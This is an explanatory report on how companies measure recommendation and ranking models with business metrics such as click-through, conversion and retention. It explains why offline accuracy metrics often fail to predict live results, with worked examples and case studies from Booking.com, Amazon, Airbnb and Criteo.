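# Business metrics as tests of deployed recommendation and ranking models

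## What do click-through, conversion and the other business metrics measure?

A recommender chooses which items to show a user, such as products in a shop, videos in an app or posts in a feed. Most recommenders contain a ranker, a model that orders items by a predicted score. Search engines use rankers too. Automated recommenders date from the mid-1990s. According to Castells and Jannach's *Recommender Systems* (2023), for almost two decades researchers judged them mainly by how closely they predicted users' star ratings, and only later by how well they ordered a list.

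Companies that run recommenders want sales, subscriptions or advertising income. They judge a live system by business metrics, which are quantities they measure on real users and treat as measures of commercial success. The usual metrics are clicks, purchases, time spent and retention. Each counts events at some point in a chain that begins when a user opens a page, and what it can miss depends largely on that point.

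### From a request to a training example

Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the whole recommendation process for Instagram's Explore page, where people go to find posts that are new to them. No model could score the billions of available items in real time, so the system narrows them down in stages.

The first stage is retrieval, in which several sources each pick out hundreds of candidates. Some sources follow simple rules, such as choosing whatever is trending. Others use a pair of neural networks, one for users and one for items, to turn each user and item into a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers train the pair so that a user's embedding is close to the embeddings of items the user would engage with. The system can compute and store item embeddings in advance, so when a request arrives, it only has to compute the user's embedding and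 find the closest item embeddings.

A light ranker then scores the thousands of candidates and passes on the best 100. Meta trains it to guess which items the next model would place near the top. That next model, the heavy ranker, predicts for each item the probability of several actions, and a formula combines the predictions into one score:

Score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) − c × P(see less) + …

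Meta chooses the weights a, b and c. Suppose they are 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 20 for a "see less" request. A post with probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 for these actions scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. A post with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.002 scores 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.41 and ranks higher, although people would be less likely to click on it. A last step applies fixed rules, such as removing potentially harmful posts or separating two posts by the same author.

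The system logs what it showed the user and whether the user acted or scrolled on. For Reels, Instagram's short videos, the ranker predicts actions that include commenting, resharing, following the author and watching for less than three seconds, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*. An online shop records different events. The Chinese retailer JD.com labels each logged item as exposure, click, add-to-cart or order, and in *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) its engineers trained a recommender on one month of these logs and tested it on the next day's.

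The log is also the next model's training data. Explore's models can retrain every hour. *TGR* (2026) reports that when Tencent put a new retrieval model into full service, the items it retrieved and users' reactions to them gradually entered the training data. Companies therefore add up user actions to judge a model, and engineers use the same actions as labels to train its successor. The log records reactions only to items that the system in service at the time, called the logging policy, showed to users.

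Most large systems still keep these stages separate, and a business metric scores the chain as a whole. When LinkedIn engineers replaced only the retrieval step of a people recommender, clicks per impression rose by 7.5%, less than the offline improvement. *PAIR* (2026) attributes the difference to everything downstream: the ranker, the presentation and the user's situation. The separate stages may not last. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts on the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (July 2026) that the company hopes eventually to collapse them into one model.

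### The business metrics

*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews published field tests of recommenders and sorts the measures into five groups: click-through, adoption and conversion, sales and revenue, effects on the distribution of sales, and user behaviour and engagement. The paper treats retention as part of engagement, but this report covers retention separately because companies often use engagement to predict it.

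The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system showed an item or a list. If a shop shows a row of ten products 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, its CTR is 5% per row and 0.5% per product. News sites rely on CTR heavily because it is quick and easy to count, many of them earn money from advertising, and reading starts with a click. CTR also depends on layout. In one news test that Jannach and Jugovac describe, a better algorithm raised CTR by 35%, while changing the position and size of the recommendation box raised it by 100%. The CTR of a recommendation box also leaves out clicks elsewhere on the page. An improved recommender at Google News raised CTR by about 30% among relatively active users, but it took those clicks from other parts of the page, and total clicks on the site did not rise.

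Adoption measures count a click only if the user then does something worthwhile. YouTube has used "long" click-through, which requires the user to watch a certain fraction of the video. Netflix has used a "take-rate", the share of cases in which people play a title after choosing it from a recommendation. When the user has to buy, book or apply, the usual measure is the conversion rate (CVR), the share of clicks or visits that end in that action. The denominator again has to be stated, because orders per click and orders per visit can move in opposite directions. The action counted varies by business: eBay has counted bids and purchases that follow from a recommendation, and dating sites count contacts between members.

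Sales and revenue come closest to what a shop wants. Jannach and Jugovac call them the most informative measure but warn that a company cannot always determine them directly. Tests that measured sales mostly found increases of between one and five percent. Recommending discounted items can raise revenue but hurt profit, so it matters which of the two a company measures. Counting only purchases made directly from recommendations can also miss sales. An online grocer found that such purchases added only 0.3% to revenue, while sales in one product category rose by up to 26%, apparently because the suggestions reminded people of products they then found themselves. On a booking site, the revenue metric may even conflict with the customer's interests. Jannach and Zanker (2022) point out in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* that the traveller wants the hotel that fits best, while the platform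 may prefer the one that pays the highest commission.

A recommender can also change which items people buy without changing how many. Netflix tracks this with "effective catalog size", a measure of how widely viewing is spread across its titles. The spread matters to a retailer when some products have higher margins than others. More variety for each shopper does not always mean more variety overall. In a randomised experiment at a North American online retailer, individual customers often looked at a wider range of products, but similar customers ended up at the same ones, and niche items lost market share even though their sales grew.

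Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and sessions. Advertising-funded and subscription services both use it as their main metric, but for different reasons. Advertising-funded services can sell more ads when people stay longer. Subscription services earn nothing extra from another hour of listening, but they expect people who listen more to cancel less, so they use engagement as a proxy metric for retention, which takes longer to measure. For example, the short-video app Kwai treats usage time per device as its core metric in *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), and the music service in *Gryphon* (2026) uses total listening time. Long use does not necessarily mean that people value what they get.

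Retention measures whether users are still active or subscribed after a set period. Apps commonly count the users who return one day and seven days later, called day-1 and day-7 retention. Subscription services track renewals or their opposite, churn. Of these metrics, retention is the most closely tied to a subscription company's income and the hardest to change. Jannach and Jugovac note that Netflix loses so few customers that it is difficult to trace a difference in churn to a change in the algorithm.

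### A worked example

One model can be ahead of another on one metric and behind it on another metric from the same chain. Suppose a shop gives each of two rankers 100,000 impressions (showings of an item). This example assumes that the rates are each model's true rates, because a gap of ten orders in a real test could easily be chance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
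| CTR (clicks ÷ impressions) | 4% | 5% |
| Clicks | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| CVR (orders ÷ clicks) | 3% | 2.2% |
| Orders | 120 | 110 |

Model B brings in 25% more clicks than A but 8% fewer orders. To match A's 120 orders with its 5,000 clicks, B would need a CVR of 2.4%. If B had kept all of A's 4,000 clicks and added 1,000 more, orders would have stayed at 120 or risen. They fell, so B must have displaced some items that people would have bought.

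Which model is better depends on how the company earns its money. A site that advertisers pay per click would choose B. A shop would choose A, unless B's buyers spend enough more per order to bring in more revenue. For example, if the average order is $50 with A and $55 with B, revenue is $6,000 with A and $6,050 with B.

Clicks do not turn into sales at a fixed rate, and in live systems conversions sometimes rise less than clicks and sometimes more. Meta (2026) credited a new ad ranker on Instagram with a 5% rise in ad CTR and a 3% rise in ad conversions among targeted users. If the number of impressions held steady, each click became about 2% less likely to end in a conversion, although advertisers still gained overall. On Facebook, conversions rose more than clicks. During Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li reported that a set of model improvements had raised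 ad clicks by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. At eBay, a new ranking method raised CTR by about 3% and revenue by 6%.

### Offline metrics

Measuring any number in the table above requires showing the model's output to real users. Before doing that, engineers compute offline metrics, which are scores on stored data. They hide part of the log, let the model rank the items in it, and check the ranking against what users did. Suppose a model gives five posts the following click probabilities, and the hidden log shows that the user clicked on two of them.

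| Position | Predicted probability | Clicked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | no |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked item has a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Two clicked and three unclicked posts make six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly and gets one wrong, scoring an unclicked post 0.7 and a clicked one 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an average AUC of 0.5. JD.com computes AUC separately for each user and then averages the results. This is sensible because a pooled AUC also rises when a model distinguishes frequent clickers from rare ones, which doesn't help it order the items on any one person's page.

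Log loss measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average, over all items, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. The clicked post at 0.9 contributes 0.11, and the unclicked post at 0.7 contributes 1.20, because the model gave the true outcome a probability of just 0.3. The average over the five is 0.46, and lower is better. Halving all five predictions leaves the AUC at 0.83, since the order is the same, but worsens log loss to 0.53. This matters wherever a formula adds probabilities, as Explore's does. A model that halved every P(click) but left P(like) alone would change the order of the page with no change in its AUC for clicks.

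Recall at k is the share of relevant items that appear in the top k places. Here it is 1/2 at k = 2 and 2/2 at k = 3. It suits the retrieval stage, which is meant to pass every relevant item on to the ranking stage.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses only the position of each user's first relevant item. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that position, so this user scores 1. If another user's first relevant item is fourth, that user scores 0.25, and the mean over the two is 0.625.

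Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) counts every relevant item but gives less weight to those further down the list. An item at position i adds its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1) to the score. The clicks at positions 1 and 3 add up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect order, with both clicked items at the top, would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92.

None of the five metrics includes prices, subscriptions or later visits. They can in principle use orders instead of clicks as labels, but they would still measure agreement with past records.

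### Live experiments and the size of a gain

Companies measure a model's effect on business metrics with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results. Interleaving instead merges two rankers' results into one list and counts how many items users choose from each. It compares the rankings directly, but it cannot show which ranker would keep people subscribed, because each user sees results from both at once.

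Most gains that large companies find in A/B tests of systems that already work well are small. *UniFormer* (2026), for example, reports a test of a new ranking model on the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

| Test | Metric | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, main app (*UniFormer*) | Time in the app | +0.10% |
| | Watch time | +0.73% |
| Kwai Brazil (*Multi-Decoder OneRec*) | Usage time per device | +0.37% |
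| | Day-7 retained users | +0.19% |
| Music service (*Gryphon*) | Total listening time | +0.25%, not statistically significant |
| Tencent media platform (*TGR*) | CTR | +0.60% |
| | Reading time | +1.70% |

LinkedIn's 7.5% change was in clicks on a single feature. Measures that cover a whole app change less, partly because one model influences only some of what people do there.

On Meta's July 2026 call, Li said the company had shipped its largest single-release ranking improvement to Reels so far, with faster computation and a design that draws on more of each user's history. She said it raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points (0.15%), or 15 more visits for every 10,000, and that reshares and time spent had done particularly well.

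A 0.15% increase in sessions is large in absolute terms because Instagram has 2 billion daily users. If each opens the app at least once a day, the release added at least 3 million sessions daily. The gain's value in money is harder to estimate, because Meta put no dollar figure on it and did not separate Instagram's advertising revenue from the $59.4 billion that all its apps earned in the quarter. If advertising revenue rises in proportion to sessions, each $10 billion of quarterly Instagram revenue would grow by $15 million, or $60 million over a year. The true figure could be lower if the extra sessions are short and show few advertisements, or higher because time spent also rose strongly.

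On the same call, Li said that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations in Feed and Reels. Sessions and time spent are different metrics, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the gap is wide. It would take 64 releases as large as Meta's largest to raise sessions by 10%.

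## Does a more accurate model bring in more business?

Engineers can score hundreds of models on stored data in the time it takes to test a few live, so they use offline metrics to decide which models to try on users. This works only if models with better offline scores tend to do better with users. At Amazon, the ranker with the better offline score almost always led to more sales. At Booking.com, larger offline gains did not bring larger gains in conversion. Both findings can be true, because Amazon's researchers tested whether offline scores identify the better of two models, while Booking.com's tested whether they predict how much better it will do.

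### Early comparisons and simulations

In most of the early comparisons of offline and live results that Jannach and Jugovac reviewed, the model that was most accurate offline was neither the most successful live nor the one whose recommendations seemed most accurate to users. Florent Garcin and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2014 at swissinfo.ch, a Swiss news site. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) cite it among the studies in which offline metrics did not predict live performance. They also mention a study in which several models ran side by side at a small e-commerce site, a method Wilm and Normann consider too expensive for most large platforms.

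Finding the single best model is a demanding test, because an offline metric that is useful for comparing models can still rank the wrong one first. Suppose the true order of five models is A, B, C, D, E and the offline order is B, A, C, D, E. The offline order is right for nine of the ten pairs but has the wrong model at the top. Jannach and Jugovac accept that metrics such as NDCG or MRR may predict business value, but argue that each company has to check this for its own business, partly because two algorithms with similar accuracy can recommend largely different items.

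*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, where the researchers could set users' tastes and observe all their reactions. In one of these, 1,000 users rated 1,700 items from 1 to 5. Users came to like a topic more after seeing it, but got bored if it came up too often. Each recommender started with 100,000 ratings, recommended items, and retrained on the users' reactions until it had 200,000.

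Offline scores predicted users' average ratings in all six environments, but once a recommender's NDCG was high, raising it further barely improved the ratings. Krauth and colleagues suggest that large companies may already have reached this point, because they have so much data that current algorithms may predict almost as well as possible.

Some recommenders did better than their offline scores implied. A neural network called AutoRec was barely better than random recommendations at first, but quickly matched the best recommenders once it could train on users' reactions to its own recommendations. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items had almost the same NDCG as random choice, but later did much better because seeing the same topics repeatedly made users like them more. A test on stored data misses both effects because the model's recommendations can't change the data.

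These simulations probably make offline metrics look better than they are in practice. The researchers drew the initial ratings at random from all user-item pairs, whereas a company's logging policy determines which items its log covers. The simulated users also rated items but never had to pay for anything.

### Predicting the size of a gain

The best-known evidence against relying on offline accuracy comes from Booking.com. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that the travel agent runs hundreds of machine-learned models and validates all of them in randomised experiments. A 2019 paper by the same three researchers compared how much new versions of models had improved offline with how much they had changed business results.

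Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the paper, describes the comparison, which covered 23 classifiers and rankers. The company measured offline gains by AUC for classifiers and MRR for rankers. It measured live gains in randomised trials that counted only users whom the change affected. The correlation between offline gain and change in conversion rate was −0.1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

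With so few comparisons, the true correlation could be well above or below −0.1. The article mentions a 90% confidence interval but does not give its limits. Fisher's transformation, the standard approximation, gives a range of about −0.44 to 0.26 for 23 independent comparisons, or −0.34 to 0.15 for the 46 pair comparisons the article also mentions. Either way, a strong positive correlation among these models is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Booking.com would have needed about 85 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level.

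*150 successful machine learning models* (2019) proposes several reasons why a more accurate model may not bring in more business, such as extra clicks that do not lead to bookings.

In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval*, Wang, Yang and other engineers at Kuaishou (2024) found a much closer relationship in advertising. They ran live A/B tests on several models that differed in input data, training objective, structure and size, then checked how closely the revenue results followed a straight line when plotted against each offline metric. The models came from matching and pre-ranking, two early stages of the company's ad system that do the same jobs as retrieval and the light ranker at Instagram.

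The engineers also designed a metric, R/R\*, which divides the expected revenue of the ads that a model puts at the top by the expected revenue of the ads that the full system would put there. If three ads are expected to earn $10, $8 and $1 per thousand showings, the best two would earn $18 together. A model that picks the $10 and $1 ads scores 11/18, or 0.61, while a model that picks the $8 and $1 ads scores 9/18, or 0.50. Recall at 2 is 1/2 for both models because each picked one of the best two ads, although the first model would earn more.

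The table gives R², the share of the variation in live revenue that the straight line accounts for. OPA measures how often a model puts two ads in the right order.

| Offline metric | R² in pre-ranking | R² in matching |
|---|---|---|
| R/R\* | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| NDCG | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| OPA | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Booking.com's correlation of −0.1 corresponds to an R² of 0.01. At Kuaishou, even ordinary NDCG predicted revenue well in pre-ranking, and adding the value of each ad improved the prediction at both stages. R/R\* used the top two ads here because that gave the best fit. This choice slightly overstates how well the metric predicts revenue, but R/R\* predicted it better than the other three metrics at both stages for every number of ads from one to six.

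Among the conventional metrics, NDCG fitted revenue best in pre-ranking and recall fitted it best in matching. All but OPA fitted revenue less well in matching than in pre-ranking. The engineers attribute this to the several sources that supply candidate ads in parallel, because the others can offset an improvement in any one of them.

Netflix has reported a similarly close fit for a different kind of offline number, an estimate from logs of how much engagement each row of titles on the homepage adds. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) compares these estimates with the engagement lost when the company removed rows in 11 A/B tests, and reports an R² of 0.82. The method estimates the change in engagement directly instead of scoring accuracy, much as R/R\* is built from expected revenue.

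### Predicting the winner

An engineer choosing between two models needs to know only which is better. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice in Amazon's product search. It uses 114 comparisons between pairs of rankers. In each one, Amazon had interleaved the two rankers' results and measured which ranker led shoppers to buy more units. The difference was statistically significant in 101 of the comparisons.

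The researchers then replayed about two million recent searches and scored the rankers with 36 offline metrics. Some were versions of NDCG, and others averaged the relevance of the top 10 or 20 products, ignoring their order. The most important difference was in what counted as relevant. In one group of metrics, a product was relevant to a search if someone had bought it in that search. Another group used purchase probability, the number of times people bought a product after a given query divided by the number of times they saw it. The researchers corrected this for position, since people pay more attention to products near the top.

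With the best purchase-based metrics, the ranker with the higher offline score also sold more in 98 of the 101 pairs (97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 99%). With purchase probabilities, it sold more in only 66% to 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The corrected labels did much worse, which is surprising, and the paper does not test why. One possible reason is that purchase probability averages over everyone who typed the same query. Two people who search for "running shoes" may want different pairs, and the average does not show who bought which.

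The usual offline checks would not have revealed the problem. Engineers often prefer metrics that show significant differences between models. The NDCG metrics that used purchase probability did this for at least 99.1% of the 6,328 possible pairs of rankers, slightly more than those that used purchases, but with two million searches, almost any difference is significant. The two kinds of NDCG often ordered rankers differently, and only the live results showed which kind to trust. The rank correlations between the two kinds were 0.36 to 0.49, which means that they put at most about 70% to 75% of pairs in the same order.

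Because Amazon's test used interleaving, it cannot show whether either ranker would raise Amazon's total sales. The study also does not show whether a larger offline lead meant a larger lead in purchases.

*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a similar experience at a delivery app. With two earlier rankers, gains in MRR had consistently led to gains in live tests. After a new ranker improved on both rankers offline, the team tested it for two weeks in the app's ten largest countries. Conversion rose by 0.16%, and the rate at which people ordered from a store for the first time rose by 5.5%. However, a team that tests only models that have improved offline cannot learn whether a model with a lower MRR would have sold more.

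### Accuracy on clicks and accuracy on orders

Many recommenders are trained on clicks because orders are rare. Wilm and Normann tested how much accuracy in predicting clicks contributes to sales at OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained one neural network to predict both which product a shopper would click next and whether the shopper would order it. Engineers could change the weight of each task without retraining, so the same model could serve five random groups of users, each with a different setting. The test ran for two weeks in 2024 and covered about 26.5 million impressions.

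The researchers used two offline metrics. Recall at 20 is the share of clicked products that the model placed in its top 20. The other metric, which they call order density, is the share of those products that the shopper went on to order. Suppose the test data has 1,000 clicks. If the model places 400 of the clicked products in its top 20, and shoppers ordered 12 of those, recall is 40% and order density is 3%. Multiplying the two gives 1.2%, the share of all clicks where the product was in the top 20 and was then ordered.

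| A 1% rise in | went with a change in | of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | CTR | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall | CVR (orders ÷ clicks) | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
| Order density | CVR | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

The settings with higher recall brought more clicks, but each click was less likely to lead to an order. A CTR 0.9% higher and a CVR 0.2% lower still give about 0.7% more orders per impression (1.009 × 0.998 ≈ 1.007). Wilm and Normann found that units sold also rose. In the worked example in the previous section, by contrast, the shop with more clicks lost orders because its CVR fell by more than a quarter.

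OTTO's result applies to a choice between settings of one model. All five settings lie on a single trade-off between clicks and orders, so the same percentages need not hold for two models with different designs or data. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the regression used individual impressions, and the many impressions from one shopper are likely to resemble each other.

### Why Booking.com and Amazon can both be right

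The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Booking.com | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Classifiers and rankers with many different jobs | Rankers for product search |
| Offline label | Depends on the model's job | A purchase, for the best metrics |
| Live measure | Conversion rate, in randomised trials | Units bought, by interleaving |
| Question | Do larger offline gains bring larger live gains? | Does the same ranker win offline and live? |
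| Pairs in the main result | Old and new versions of models in use | The 101 of 114 pairs with a significant live difference |

No study has applied both analyses to the same models, so any explanation of the gap is an inference from these differences.

The offline label probably explains a good part of the difference between these results. Amazon's best offline metrics and its live measure both counted purchases in a search. Some of Booking.com's models predicted how flexible a traveller was about dates or destinations. Predicting flexibility more accurately may not help anyone find a hotel, because the website still has to make use of the prediction. The Amazon study offers some direct support for this explanation. On the same 101 pairs, changing the label from purchases to purchase probabilities cut agreement from 97% to 78% or less. Kuaishou's results fit too, since the metric closest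 to revenue predicted revenue best.

Booking.com and Amazon also asked different questions. Suppose four updates raise offline accuracy by 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and raise conversion by 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively. Every update improves both accuracy and conversion, yet the correlation between the two sets of gains is exactly zero. Booking.com's correlation of −0.1 therefore doesn't show how often a more accurate model was better for business, and Amazon's 97% doesn't show whether a large offline lead is worth more than a small one.

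The selection of pairs could widen the gap further. Amazon's headline figure leaves out the 13 pairs that were too close to call. The paper's percentages imply that its best metrics correctly predicted about 107 of all 114 pairs, including about 9 of those 13. Some of the four misses among the 13 may not be errors, because chance could have reversed the live result.

Booking.com may have had the opposite problem. A company that updates a model already in use often compares two versions with similar accuracy, and a narrow range of offline gains hides a relationship that would be clear over a wider one. If the correlation across all possible models is ρ, and the tested models have only a fraction u of the full spread in offline scores, the correlation among the tested models is

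r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. With a full correlation of 0.8 and a fifth of the spread, r is 0.26, at the top of the range estimated above for Booking.com. Random error in the live tests would lower it. A correlation near zero among updates is therefore weak evidence that a very inaccurate model would sell as much as a good one. This does not prove that Booking.com's offline metrics worked well over a wider range, because the spread of its models relative to all possible models is unknown.

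But a team choosing its next update needs to compare models within the narrow range. An offline metric may be good enough to reject poor models but not to rank the few that remain.

### How well findings carry over

Even a well-chosen metric may work on one service and fail on another. One reason is that logs cover only a small part of what each user would like. If a model recommends a good film that the user never came across, the test counts it as a mistake.

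In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked around a hundred versions of recommenders by NDCG on ordinary data, then again on much fuller data about the same kind of items. The fuller film data came from 51 users of the site MovieLens, who rated their interest in films that several algorithms had recommended. The fuller video data came from Kuaishou, where 1,411 users had watched almost all of 3,327 short videos.

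Neither dataset measures sales, but the test shows whether an offline ranking reflects users' reactions. For films, the best offline design put roughly 72% of model pairs in the same order as the fuller data did (a rank correlation of 0.43). When the test counted only the top ten films in each list, the highest share was about 65%. The best model by this top-ten test came 40th of 97 in the offline ranking that agreed most closely with the test.

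For videos, the two rankings were closer to being the reverse of each other, agreeing on only about 20% to 42% of pairs, whichever items, cut-offs and definitions of relevance the researchers used. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that their set-up may be part of the reason, because it treated watch time as a rating and did not test models on data later than their training data. They did not test these causes separately, so the result is more a warning about this kind of evaluation than an estimate for video apps in general.

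The relationship between offline and live metrics can also change within one company. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares the two over two phases of A/B tests. Copilot suggests code edits and is not a recommender in the sense used here, but its developers also have to choose models before users see them. Among 18 pairings of an offline metric with a live one, some correlations changed sign between phases. In the first phase, for example, a measure of how often a model held back from suggesting an edit had a weak positive correlation with the amount of suggested code that programmers kept. In the second phase, the correlation was negative. Another offline score was only weakly related to live results among nine later models, whose scores fell within a narrow range.

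A company that has matched an offline metric to its past A/B tests needs to keep adding new tests. It also needs to test some models that score slightly worse offline, because otherwise it can't find out whether the metric is rejecting models that are actually better.

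## Why can accuracy rise while business results do not?

*150 successful machine learning models* gives four possible reasons why more accurate models did not raise conversion at Booking.com. Some models predicted a proxy metric such as clicks. In other cases, there was little value left to gain, or the old and new models agreed about most users. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle people. Other companies have traced the problem to biased logs, metrics that leave out how a system uses its predictions, and live systems that differ from the ones engineers tested.

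### The model predicts a proxy

One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. The researchers, quoted by Data Science Central, said that people clicked, presumably to compare the hotels, but that so many similar options overwhelmed them and conversion suffered. A model like this can predict clicks very well.

*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case at Airbnb, where hosts rent out homes. A neural network learned about each home separately, from its ID number, but NDCG rose only on the training data, because even the most popular home can take at most 365 bookings a year, too few to learn from. Guests view homes far more often than they book them, and long views tended to go with bookings, so the engineers trained the network to predict both long views and bookings. In a live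 test, long views rose by a large margin but bookings did not change, even though Airbnb ranked the homes by the booking prediction alone. Homes with many long views per booking included expensive ones, ones with confusing descriptions, and funny ones.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Clicks, already an imperfect proxy for bookings, can become a worse one when a model is trained to increase them. Suppose 3% of clicks on a site led to a booking before anyone tried to increase clicks. At that rate, 1,000 extra clicks would bring 30 extra bookings. But a model trained for clicks will show whatever produces them, including a row of near-identical hotels, and 1,000 clicks gained this way might bring only five bookings or even put some people off booking. A company therefore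 can't rely on a strong correlation in past data to predict what will happen if it increases the proxy.

Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes experiments in which a team's changes raised a proxy by 20% but barely moved the long-term metric it stood for. Not every proxy fails completely. At OTTO, settings that increased clicks also increased the number of products sold, although each click was worth a little less.

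### The log reflects the old system

Users can click only on what the old system showed them (exposure bias), and they click more on whatever it placed near the top (position bias). These biases can make a copy of the old system look more accurate than a ranker that users would prefer.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with three slots. Everyone looks at the first slot, half look at the second and a quarter look at the third. The old system always shows items A, B and C in that order and never shows D. Nobody clicks more than once.

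| Item | Old position | People who look | Chance of a click if they look | Clicks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 2 | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| C | 3 | 250 | 16% | 40 |
| D | Not shown | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The most appealing item, D, has no clicks, and the least appealing, A, has the most. A new ranker that copies the old order (A, B, C, D) gets an MRR of (100 × 1 + 60 × 1/2 + 40 × 1/3) ÷ 200, or 0.72. A ranker that orders the items by their true appeal (D, C, B, A) gets (100 × 1/4 + 60 × 1/3 + 40 × 1/2) ÷ 200, or about 0.33. With real users, however, the second ranker would get 310 clicks (200 on D, 80 on C and 30 on B), compared with 200 for the copy.

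Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, split the probability of a booking into the same two factors:

P(booking) = P(the home suits the guest) × P(the guest looks at it)

The second factor depends on the home's position, which the previous model determined. A model trained to predict bookings therefore partly learns to reproduce the previous model's rankings.

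Because of exposure bias, an offline test at Airbnb also failed to show that a change would reduce bookings. Guests tended to book homes cheaper than the median in their search results, so the engineers tried to rank cheaper homes higher. They added a preference for low prices to the model's training and made it as strong as they could without lowering offline NDCG. In the live test, the average price of the results fell by 3.3%, but bookings fell by 0.67%. The offline test had only reordered the top results in the logs, which the old model had already selected as good. The live model ranked every available home, so it could also bring up cheap homes that the old model had kept out of the top results.

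Position bias can build up over several generations of models. Airbnb's early models relied heavily on low prices because price was easy to learn from. Cheap homes ranked high, which brought them more bookings, and later models trained on those bookings overestimated how much guests cared about price. When the engineers corrected for position, bookings rose by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%. Bookings of boutique hotels, which earlier models had ranked poorly, rose by 1.1%.

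Exposure bias is a particular problem for the early stages of a recommender, which must score many items that no user has seen. Yin, Tao and colleagues (2023) note that the labelled items available for training in such systems differ greatly from the candidates the models score live, especially in advertising.

Engineers can also distort the test data by sampling it. To reduce computation, they often train on only a sample of the items that users ignored. LinkedIn's engineers found that testing on such a sample inflated AUC and made it a worse guide to live results, and they now test on the full data (*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, 2026).

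### The metric leaves out how the system uses predictions

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 2% of the ads that it gives a 2% chance of a click are clicked. AUC does not measure calibration, so doubling every predicted CTR leaves AUC unchanged.

In an ad auction, predicting twice the true click-through rate (CTR) can lose an advertiser money. Suppose the advertiser values a click at $1 and an ad's true CTR is 1%, so showing it once is worth 1 cent. If the model predicts 2%, the advertiser bids 2 cents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is between 1 and 2 cents, the advertiser wins because of the error and pays more than the impression is worth. If that bid is below 1 cent, the advertiser wins at the same price with or without the error, and if it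 is above 2 cents, the advertiser loses either way.

If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 cents, a bid of 1 cent wins a quarter of the auctions at an average profit of half a cent, which comes to $1.25 per thousand auctions. A bid of 2 cents wins half of them at an average price of 1 cent, so the advertiser makes no profit, even though the two models that produce these bids have the same AUC.

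*Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions* (Chapelle, 2015) tested metrics for this problem at Criteo, a company that buys advertising space and earns money when people click. Criteo bids pv, where p is the model's predicted probability of a click and v is the value of a click. If pv is greater than the highest rival bid, c, Criteo wins and its profit is av − c, where a is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.

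The obvious offline metric replays past auctions with the new model's bids and adds up the profit. But the log contains only auctions that Criteo won. A model that always bids more than the old one would win every one of them again at the same prices, so it would get the same score as the old model however much it overbid. Chapelle's preferred metric, expected utility, avoids this by averaging the profit over other bids that the rival might have made:

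EU = ∫₀^{pv} (av − c̃) Pr(c̃ | c) dc̃

Here c̃ is a possible rival bid, and Pr(c̃ | c) is its probability given the logged bid c. Overbidding now lowers the score because some possible rival bids fall between the impression's value and the model's bid.

Chapelle compared two click models in a four-day A/B test across 25 groups of websites and checked how closely each metric matched the differences in profit.

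| Offline metric | Correlation with live profit |
|---|---|
| Replayed profit | 0.24 |
| Squared error | 0.28 |
| Squared error, weighted by the value of a click | 0.44 |
| Expected utility | 0.61 |

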